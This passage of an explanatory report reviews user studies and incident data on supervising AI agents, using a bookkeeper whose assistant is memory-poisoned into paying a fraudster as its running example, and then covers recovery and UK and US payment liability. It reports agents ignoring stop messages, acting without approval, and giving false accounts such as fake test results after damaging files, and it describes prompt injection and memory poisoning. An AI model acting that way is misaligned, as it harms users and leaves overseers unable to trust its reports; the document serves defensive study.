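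Technical knowledge offered no obvious protection. In the group with the weakest warning, people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. The experts were also slightly behind in the other two groups. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output but take the process behind it for granted. The weakest-warning group had only 69 experts and 114 others, so its gap of 2.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The result for education is stronger, since people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for the rest.

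### What the memory scenarios tested

The paper uses the word "memory" broadly, and of its three memory scenarios, the library task is the closest to memory poisoning. The poisoned guide was already in the agent's document store when the user asked for advice, just as the false note about the supplier is already in memory when the genuine invoice arrives. None of the IT professionals noticed anything wrong with the recommended package, while 8.1% of the other users did.

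In the flight booking, the agent carried a true fact into a message where it didn't belong, as in the landlord's letter that mentioned a suspended nursing licence. The email task was an ordinary prompt injection, since the hostile message did its harm in the same session that the agent read it. Participants noticed 9.3% of those attacks when shown the weakest warning.

All of this happened within about 40 minutes, so a participant who grew suspicious of the library recommendation could have asked the agent about it while the task was fresh in her mind. The bookkeeper would have to remember a supplier's email from a month ago and connect it with a payment that looks routine. She would probably do worse than HAT-Lab's participants, but the experiment did not test such a long delay.

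### Twenty students and an email to a professor

A smaller study seems more encouraging. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the personal agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. All the students knew ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything like it. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for trust, wanting the agent to ask before acting, and how well the task had gone.

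| Task | Trust | Wish to approve first | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email, and they wanted to approve it far more than any other task. Importance alone can't explain this, because the researchers had designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes, and students were relaxed about it. In that task, the agent only told them which file to submit, and they could look at the file before doing anything. The email went to another person, and they couldn't take it back.

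This version of OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the user first. All 20 students complained about that, and 18 said they wanted a preview, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without separate approval. Better writing would not prevent this regret, because it isn't about the quality of the result.

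The term is awkward here because the task was to have the agent draft *and send* the email. One student admitted having told it to send the message, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". So the students had explicitly given permission, then realized afterwards that they had not meant it to cover the last step. Similarly, when the bookkeeper types "deal with this invoice", her assistant can follow the instruction exactly and still do something she would have stopped if it had asked.

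Delegation regret also appeared when nothing left the computer. In the planning task, eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without mentioning it. They liked the schedule but were bothered that they had learned about the file by accident.

Several features of the study weaken the comparison between tasks. All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, when OpenClaw was still new to them. The email task also had the lowest success rating, which could explain part of the drop in trust. The students were reacting to only one version of one agent, and a product that shows a draft before sending might have scored differently.

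### Whether the two studies conflict

Virginia Tech's students adjusted their trust to the task, while HAT-Lab's participants almost never noticed when an action had gone wrong. These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. The Virginia Tech students said how they felt about kinds of action, and nobody attacked the agent, so they had no deception to detect. HAT-Lab tested whether people could spot a particular action that had gone wrong.

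HAT-Lab contains a result much like Virginia Tech's. Its participants also rated the severity of each type of attack, and they rated the one on the depression report highest, at 4.33 out of 5. They could tell that a false medical score was more serious than an odd spelling in a letter, but they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on that report.

The gap is clearest for email because both studies included it. The students wanted to approve outgoing emails more than anything else, but HAT-Lab's users noticed fewer than one in ten attacks when their agent handled email. People who want to approve actions are not necessarily good at judging them, and most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through.

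If people know which kinds of action worry them, they can set sensible rules in advance, such as requiring a preview of every outgoing email. But they may well approve a bad email when the preview appears, so their sense of risk can't replace a check on the email's contents.

### Confidence that stayed flat

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared programmers' confidence with their success at detecting errors. In the study, 36 people worked on six short programming tasks with an AI agent. For two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. For another two, it wrote code with an obvious fault that failed an automatic check. For the last two, it wrote code with a silent fault, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions had explained that the check covered only basic functions.

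One silent fault was in a billing program, where the agent's code added up a customer's charges but did not subtract refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%). Their average confidence hardly depended on whether they had succeeded:

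| | Faults fixed | Confidence when fixed | Confidence when missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three tasks | 27.8% | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Last three tasks | 51.4% | 4.22 | 3.94 |

If participants fixed every obvious fault and left the correct code alone, 171 of their 214 finished programs (80%) were right, so an average confidence rating slightly above 4 out of 5 seems fair for the session as a whole. But trust that is reasonable on average can be useless for telling which piece of work needs another look, as with the bookkeeper's two tasks.

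Most people who missed a fault had made some effort to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required check. In 40 cases they tested something related to the requirements, and in 35 of these the test produced evidence of the fault. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and repaired the code in 26. In two more cases they repaired it by other routes. Most often, people failed at the first step because they reran the example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work, instead of testing the requirements. The bookkeeper would make the same mistake if she asked her assistant whether the new bank details were correct and it checked them against the false note.

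The time people took was a better sign of success than how sure they felt. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of this difference is the time needed to make the repair. Ratings of thoroughness were also slightly informative when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each rating with that person's usual one. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

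Skill helped here, unlike in HAT-Lab. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the contrast with HAT-Lab makes sense. A good programmer can find a missing subtraction by reading the code, whereas knowing how to code doesn't help anyone see text an attacker has hidden in a CV. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many faults people fixed.

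### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervising an agent step by step is safer than judging its finished work. They built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern, a design that pushes visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A familiar example is a consent box for data sharing that is already ticked.

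Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone. For eight others, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, and could pause it or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions. Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. According to the paper's text, supervision improved results on 14 designs, but its figures show improvement on ten, no change on four that everyone avoided both ways, and worse results on two.

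Operator may deserve much of the credit. When the researchers had tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Dividing the supervision results along that line gives a less comfortable picture:

| What Operator did when tested by itself | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the trap (11 designs) | 90% | 98% |
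| Stopped to ask the user (5 designs) | 33% | 54% |

When the agent left the decision to people, they still fell for the trap almost half the time. That was less often than when they worked alone, perhaps because the agent's pause drew their attention to the choice. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the figures are rough.

Supervisors also noticed less manipulation. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several said they looked only at the product the agent picked and ignored the rest of the page, a narrowed focus that Tang and colleagues call "attentional tunneling". Thirteen had to guess why the agent acted as it did. Participants ended up safer but understood less of the danger, so their safety depended on the agent being careful. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, fell for six of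 the same 16 manipulative designs without pausing to ask.

The comparison is also limited because participants watched recordings, so they couldn't take over the mouse or correct individual steps. Skipping the task counted as disagreeing, and a cautious person could avoid a trap by giving up on the purchase.

### Weeks of use, and what people think is in memory

None of these experiments followed anyone for weeks. The HAT-Lab and Virginia Tech sessions each lasted about 40 to 45 minutes, and the programmers finished within one session. None of the experiments tested an assistant that had both persistent memory and access to the participant's own accounts. They therefore offer the least evidence about trust in the situation where the bookkeeper's mistakes do the most damage. The HAT-Lab paper, the Virginia Tech study and *Looks Fine to Me* all call for longer studies.

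Comments from two users suggest what such studies might find. Before the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A teacher in HAT-Lab, who had been using an agent under attack, said they used to check AI output two or three times, but that this agent had been "just fine".

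The programming experiment also suggests that caution can fade within minutes. When a silent fault came directly after a task with an obvious failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the result holds up, users might lose the caution they gained from a bad experience after a few good ones.

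Trust should change with experience, so a user who checks less after many correct answers may be behaving sensibly. Experience is a good guide to common errors. Suppose she checks 20 of the assistant's answers. If it is right 80% of the time on that task, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Finding no errors in 20 checks therefore distinguishes the two cases fairly well.

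Rare failures are harder to detect from experience. Suppose one email in 1,000 makes the assistant do something harmful. After 200 emails, the chance that she has seen no trouble is 0.999²⁰⁰, again about 82%, so her experience would very likely be the same as with a completely safe assistant. Months of good service can therefore give her good reason to trust it to read invoices accurately, but they are little evidence of what it will do with a fraudster's email.

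Users may also have a poor idea of what the assistant knows. For *PrivWeb* (2025), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 15 people in China who used agents that operate websites and other software. Most had no clear idea of what the agents collected, stored or shared. Without evidence, some guessed that companies used their data for training, and others that it stayed on a server. The participants were experienced users, several had PhDs, and 14 of the 15 were men, so the sample is weak evidence about ordinary office workers.

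Those interviews concerned data collection in general. The interviewers didn't ask people to list what an assistant had remembered about them and compare the list with what it had stored. Such a test would be fairly easy to run and would reveal errors in both directions. The bookkeeper may think the assistant has forgotten a supplier's email when it has kept a note, or expect it to remember her instruction to ring before paying when it has not. The second mistake is more dangerous for her because it may lead her to relax her own checks.

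### Warnings and cheap verification

HAT-Lab compared three kinds of warning. Participants noticed 8.6% of attacks with a disclaimer at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious and made them acknowledge it. The share of attacks they correctly identified apparently rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert.

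The interruption helped a great deal on some tasks and little on others:

| Task | Attacks perceived with a disclaimer | Attacks perceived with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Taxi fares | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A user can reread a letter or open a search result in a few seconds, but comparing fares or working out whether an email is authentic takes more effort. This explanation is plausible and fits the four cases, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers didn't vary how hard the same task was to check. Hossain and colleagues provide firmer evidence that easier checking helps. They compared approval screens and found that people who saw the relevant facts approved fewer unsafe requests.

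Every task contained an attack, so an alert about suspicious output was never a false alarm. Real products don't have that advantage. In an office where nearly all emails are harmless, many alerts would be false, and the bookkeeper could tire of them as people tire of approval prompts. The software also can't alert her to an attack it hasn't recognised.

A warning can also raise users' trust when it should lower it. Many people who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack said afterwards that they trusted AI more. They took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after them, and one said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". Among people who saw the interrupting alert, those who missed the attack also found the session more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5). A company that judged its warnings by user satisfaction could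 easily keep one that reassures people without protecting them.

Zhang and colleagues tested PrivWeb with 14 people. This add-on highlights private information on a web page, lets the user withhold it from the agent, and pauses the agent for the most sensitive items. PrivWeb lowered participants' sense of risk without making the work feel harder. Some of that relief may be justified, since the add-on does hide information. But it detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4%, and feeling safer doesn't show that users made better choices about what to share.

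### Practice and visible errors

After the HAT-Lab tasks, participants learned about the attacks. More than 90% of those who had noticed one with the help of the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful in future. The researchers conclude that staged attacks could train users as flight simulators train pilots. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no participants returned for a second round. The 90% figure also leaves out the people who noticed nothing, who most need the training.

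*Looks Fine to Me* is the closest thing to a test. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their programs had failed. Participants then fixed 51.4% of silent faults in the next three tasks, up from 27.8% in the first three. About 92% did some extra checking in both rounds, but in the second round their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. One participant, who had been sure of all three programs, began to suspect a trap in the questions after learning that one had failed.

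Participants' behaviour changed, but the cause is uncertain. Every participant saw the results, so the experiment had no comparison group that practised without feedback. Participants may have improved because they got used to the tasks or realised that the study contained traps. Their confidence hardly changed, and it came closer to their actual performance only because their performance improved.

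| Method | Change in what people did or noticed | Change in what people said |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | Not tested against no warning | Only 24% noticed it |
| Reminder or interrupting alert | More attacks perceived; no measure of whether people prevented the harm | Trust often rose among those who missed the attack |
| Cheap verification | Fewer unsafe approvals with better screens; larger gains from alerts on tasks that are easy to check | People found the most effective screen more demanding |
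| Practice with staged attacks | Not tested on later tasks in HAT-Lab | Over 90% of those who perceived an attack with a reminder or alert planned to be more careful |
| Visible record of errors | More faults fixed in the next round, without a comparison group | Confidence stayed about the same |
| Notices about private data | Not established | Lower sense of risk in PrivWeb's test |

The most useful record for the bookkeeper would list the assistant's errors by task. A single score of 90% would hide the difference between how well it copies amounts and how well it judges what is urgent. If the record showed that she had corrected two of the last 200 amounts and 31 of the last 200 judgements, she would know which work to check most. It would count only the errors that somebody found, so it would overstate the assistant's accuracy most on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to see.

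When attacks are rare, a firm may have no record of how its staff respond until it is too late, but it could stage attacks to find out. For example, it could send itself a harmless invoice with changed bank details every few months and note whether anyone called the supplier before approving the payment. A single test might fall on a day when staff were unusually careful. Repeating the test at irregular intervals would begin to show how their behaviour changes as they get used to the assistant, without relying on anyone's opinion of how careful they are.

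## Finding a mistake, undoing it and bearing the loss

A fraudulent invoice that gets through may go unnoticed until the supplier complains. Suppose the fraudster's email arrived on 3 September, the bookkeeper approved the £4,000 payment on 1 October, and the supplier writes on 20 October to ask where its money is. The bookkeeper has to find out what happened, stop it happening again on 1 November, and try to get the money back.

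### Why the cause is hard to find

She would probably look first at 1 October. Everything that day seems normal, because the assistant was relying on a false note from September. The note may say only that the supplier has changed banks. If it doesn't name a source, she could easily conclude that she told the assistant this herself.

Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance chief who signs a large contract on an assistant's advice and doesn't remember clicking a "Summarize with AI" button weeks earlier. Its researchers add that even users who suspected something was wrong wouldn't know how to check.

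Security staff can search further back, but not always far enough. Microsoft published queries for its Defender software that look for links containing a pre-filled request with words such as "remember". The sample queries cover a week, and staff can extend them to 30 days. The fraudster's email is 47 days old when the supplier complains. The queries would miss even a recent copy, because the email contained an ordinary false statement and no such link.

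She could also ask the assistant why it used that account number, as Microsoft suggests for suspicious recommendations. The answer may give her a lead, but she shouldn't rely on it as a record of what happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined public reports of agents damaging files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps.

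### What a useful record holds

Ordinary software should therefore write the record as each action happens. For the October payment, it might contain the following:

| Field | Example entry | What it helps her do |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trigger | 1 October, 09:14, invoice task | Find other runs of the same task |
| Account and action | Payment service, £4,000 to an account ending 4471 | Search for the same number elsewhere |
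| Memory used | "Supplier has changed banks", saved 3 September | Find the entry to delete |
| Provenance | Email from an outside address | See that the claim never came from her |
| Approval | Bookkeeper, 09:20, with the text of the prompt | Establish what she agreed to |

The memory and provenance fields matter most for a delayed error because they make it possible to trace an error in October back to its source in September. Current products give users only some of this information. The instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot cover how to view saved memories and remove them one at a time, but they don't mention a field showing where a memory came from or which actions relied on it.

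The connected accounts keep their own records, such as a spreadsheet's version history, the mailbox's sent folder and the bank statement. These records don't depend on the assistant's description of its work, so they can show actions it failed to report. However, they often list the assistant's actions under the user's name, because it acted with her permission.

### Recovery in order

Money comes before everything else. The bookkeeper should ring the bank immediately, because a fraudster can empty the receiving account within hours. The remaining steps work best in this order:

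1. **Stop running and scheduled tasks.** Otherwise the next invoice can start another payment while she is still investigating. She should also cancel any payment already queued at the bank, since pausing the assistant won't affect it.
2. **Revoke the assistant's access at the account provider.** A message telling the assistant to stop relies on the model to obey, and OpenClaw went on deleting Summer Yue's email after she had sent three. Cancelling the grant on Google's own page doesn't depend on the model. An access token that the provider has already issued may still work until it expires. If the assistant used a logged-in browser, she has to sign out of that session too.
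3. **Preserve the records.** She should save the fraudster's email, the chats, the memory entry and the spreadsheet's history before she changes any of them. The bank may ask for this evidence, and the next step destroys some of it.
4. **Find and delete the false memory.** Revoking access leaves memories in place, so she has to delete the entry as well as the chat it came from. She should also move the fraudster's email out of the connected mailbox, or the assistant could learn the same claim again once she reconnects it.
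5. **Check whatever the assistant derived from it.** The claim may survive in a summary, a saved procedure or the supplier's row in the spreadsheet. Searching every file for the account number is a good way to find copies, although the memory itself may not contain the number.
6. **Reverse the remaining actions.** If she corrected the spreadsheet while the false memory was still active, the assistant could change it back.
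7. **Warn the people affected.** By now she can tell the supplier and her colleagues exactly which messages and records were wrong. Anyone about to pay from the spreadsheet needs a warning at the start.

Before reconnecting anything, she could ask the assistant for the supplier's bank details in a new session. A wrong answer would prove that a copy of the false details remains, though a correct answer would be only weak evidence that they are gone.

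### Which actions she can undo

Her chances in step 6 depend on what the assistant did. The table runs roughly from the easiest action to undo to the hardest.

| Action | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Delete it | Nothing outside the account |
| File change | Restore an earlier version | Decisions people made from the wrong version |
| Deletion | Recover it from the bin or a backup | A permanent loss once the bin empties, after 30 days in Gmail |
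| Payment | Ask the bank to recall it | Any money the recipient has already moved |
| Sent message | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |

This order doesn't measure harm. An email with the wrong meeting time is impossible to unsend and hardly matters.

### 290 reports of damaged files

The best evidence on how often people recover comes from incidents involving files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports about programming agents from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

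In the first two groups, agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the report made the outcome clear, 31% of victims could recover easily and 29% with considerable effort, while 40% lost something permanently. 83% of users noticed at once, but the share is probably lower for agents in general, because people who never notice damage don't report it.

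The researchers traced the causes to the model, the surrounding software and the user's review. One report could have several causes.

| Cause | Reports, of 290 | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | 218 | Safeguards that failed to stop the action (147) |
| Model | 168 | An action the user had not wanted (130) |
| User's review | 105 | Approval of everything in advance (80) |

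A lack of effective user review therefore played a part in more than a third of the reports, usually because the user had switched off approval prompts. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21, so most of the reported damage came from ordinary errors. In 28, the agent had lost an instruction through compaction, which suggests that Yue's experience was not an isolated case. These counts can't be converted into a rate per user or per task, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

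The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent works on what looks like the real files. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

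Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to belong to the job, as when an installation script replaced the user's settings. The user could still reject those changes, but the test had no human reviewers, so we don't know whether anyone would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made damage easier to spot.

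YoloFS didn't slow down routine work much. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 98% of the time without it and 99% with it, and average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4.

The three missed cases most resemble the bookkeeper's. New bank details in a supplier's row look like part of processing an invoice, so an assistant would probably accept its own change. A list of the day's changes would at least give her a chance to notice it. YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, but an assistant could apply the same idea to payments by holding them in a batch until she reviewed them.

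### Who bears the loss in the UK

If the bank can't recover the £4,000, it may still have to refund the firm if the payment was unauthorised. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, a duty still in force in the August 2026 text. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at most.

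How the bookkeeper set up the assistant could change the answer:

- If she clicked "Allow" on a prompt that showed the false account number, she consented to that payment. The bank would very likely call it authorised, even though a fraudster had misled her.
- A standing permission to pay accounts on the supplier list gives her a better argument, provided the false account was not on the list. She could say that this payment fell outside the series she had agreed to. The bank could answer that it received the order through the agreed procedure. The regulations help her a little here, because the bank's record that someone used her login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment.
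- Giving the assistant her banking password weakens her position. Customers must take all reasonable steps to keep such details safe, and one who fails to do so through gross negligence bears the whole loss. The regulations don't say whether sharing a password with an assistant is grossly negligent.

The regulations are stricter for payment initiation services, which are regulated firms that send payment orders to a customer's bank at the customer's request. Such a firm must not change the payee or amount the customer specified, and it may have to compensate the bank for an unauthorised payment. These rules help the bookkeeper only if the assistant's maker provides such a service. A business larger than a micro-enterprise (broadly, one with ten or more staff) may also have agreed with its bank to give up some of these protections.

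A separate UK scheme may help even if she did authorise the payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims, including micro-enterprises, for up to £85,000 if they were tricked into sending a bank transfer. The scheme was designed for cases where a person is deceived, and it is less clear how it applies when the fraudster manipulates software instead.

Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority. In its July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, HM Treasury noted that payment rules predate AI and asked whether those on consent, authentication and liability need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that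 a separate government plan for AI in finance lists uncertainty over liability as a barrier to adoption.

The same questions arise under EU law, because the UK regulations began as Britain's version of the EU's 2015 payment services directive. Under the directive too, a payment is authorised only if the customer consents, and the provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the next business day. If a card or login is lost or stolen, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, compared with £35 in the UK.

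### Who bears it in the United States

American consumers have similar protection on paper. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual limit on their liability for unauthorised transactions at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if they report the problem in time.

The difficulty is again the word "unauthorised". For debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts, Regulation E defines it in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, for example,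 a consumer who gives access to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given.

Lawyers disagree about how well this fits an AI agent:

- Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the matter "largely settled". A user who hands over credentials, to a human or an AI, is generally responsible for what follows.
- The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious. It says consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes and that existing rules apply uncertainly.
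- Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that the banks may end up carrying the risk. Regulation E also makes them correct "an incorrect electronic fund transfer", which is a separate category from an unauthorised one.
- Baird Holm's *Shoppers Paradise or Nightmare* finds "a mass of unanswered questions" about payments that go beyond the user's limits.

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A consumer could argue that software is neither, so she never gave her login to a "person" and the exclusion doesn't apply. The bank could reply that if no other person started the transfer, she started it herself, using a tool. It could also argue that the company that runs the assistant is the person she gave her login to.

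Prompt injection makes it harder to decide whether a payment was unauthorised. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal hacks a company with which the consumer shared her details and uses them to take money. An email that injects instructions into her assistant is similar, because an outsider takes control of something she trusted. But the outsider never gets her login, and she chose to give the assistant access. If the payment did count as unauthorised, carelessness would not increase her liability, and the bank could not remove that protection by contract.

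An approval prompt gives her a chance to stop a bad payment, but it could also count against her. *Fraud in the Banking System* (Sanchez-Adams, 2025) separates unauthorised payments from those a consumer is deceived into making. The difference is whether she clicked the button or sent the payment. Clicking "Allow" looks a lot like sending it, so the click gives the bank evidence that she agreed to the payment.

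A US bookkeeper would be even worse off, because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Goodwin explains that a business generally has to accept even an unauthorised payment if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on.

Goodwin cites no court decision on a payment by an AI agent. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, reported finding no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

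### Claims against the assistant's maker

A user who can't recover a loss from the bank might turn to the company behind the assistant. Goodwin regards whether she can recover it there as the main open question, and expects the answer to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every limit the user set but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that she obviously wanted a connection she could catch.

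The makers' terms are unlikely to help a user who loses money through an assistant's mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's US consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap was the greater of $100 and the previous six months' payments. Courts and consumer law can override such caps in some cases, but a user who lost thousands would first have to show that theirs was one of them.

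Card networks have started to require better evidence. According to Goodwin, Visa makes companies that provide agent payments register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits she set and keep records of each transaction. A company that follows these rules avoids the network's fines, but its customers can still sue. The Consumer Bankers Association says the big card networks also give cardholders more protection than federal law requires. An agent that looks for the cheapest way to pay might choose a newer payment system without that extra protection.

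### Signed purchase mandates

Google proposed a more precise kind of evidence in its Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements. Others can check who signed a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. In the original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an intent mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price. A third mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved.

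Google designed this for shopping, but it could also have protected the bookkeeper, depending on what she signed. If she had signed an intent mandate for payments of up to £5,000 to the accounts on the supplier list on 1 September, the October payment would clearly have exceeded it, and software could have refused it before any money moved. But if she had signed a mandate for that one payment, with the false account number in it, the signature would prove only that she had approved the fraudster's account. She would then find it harder to dispute the payment than if she had signed nothing.
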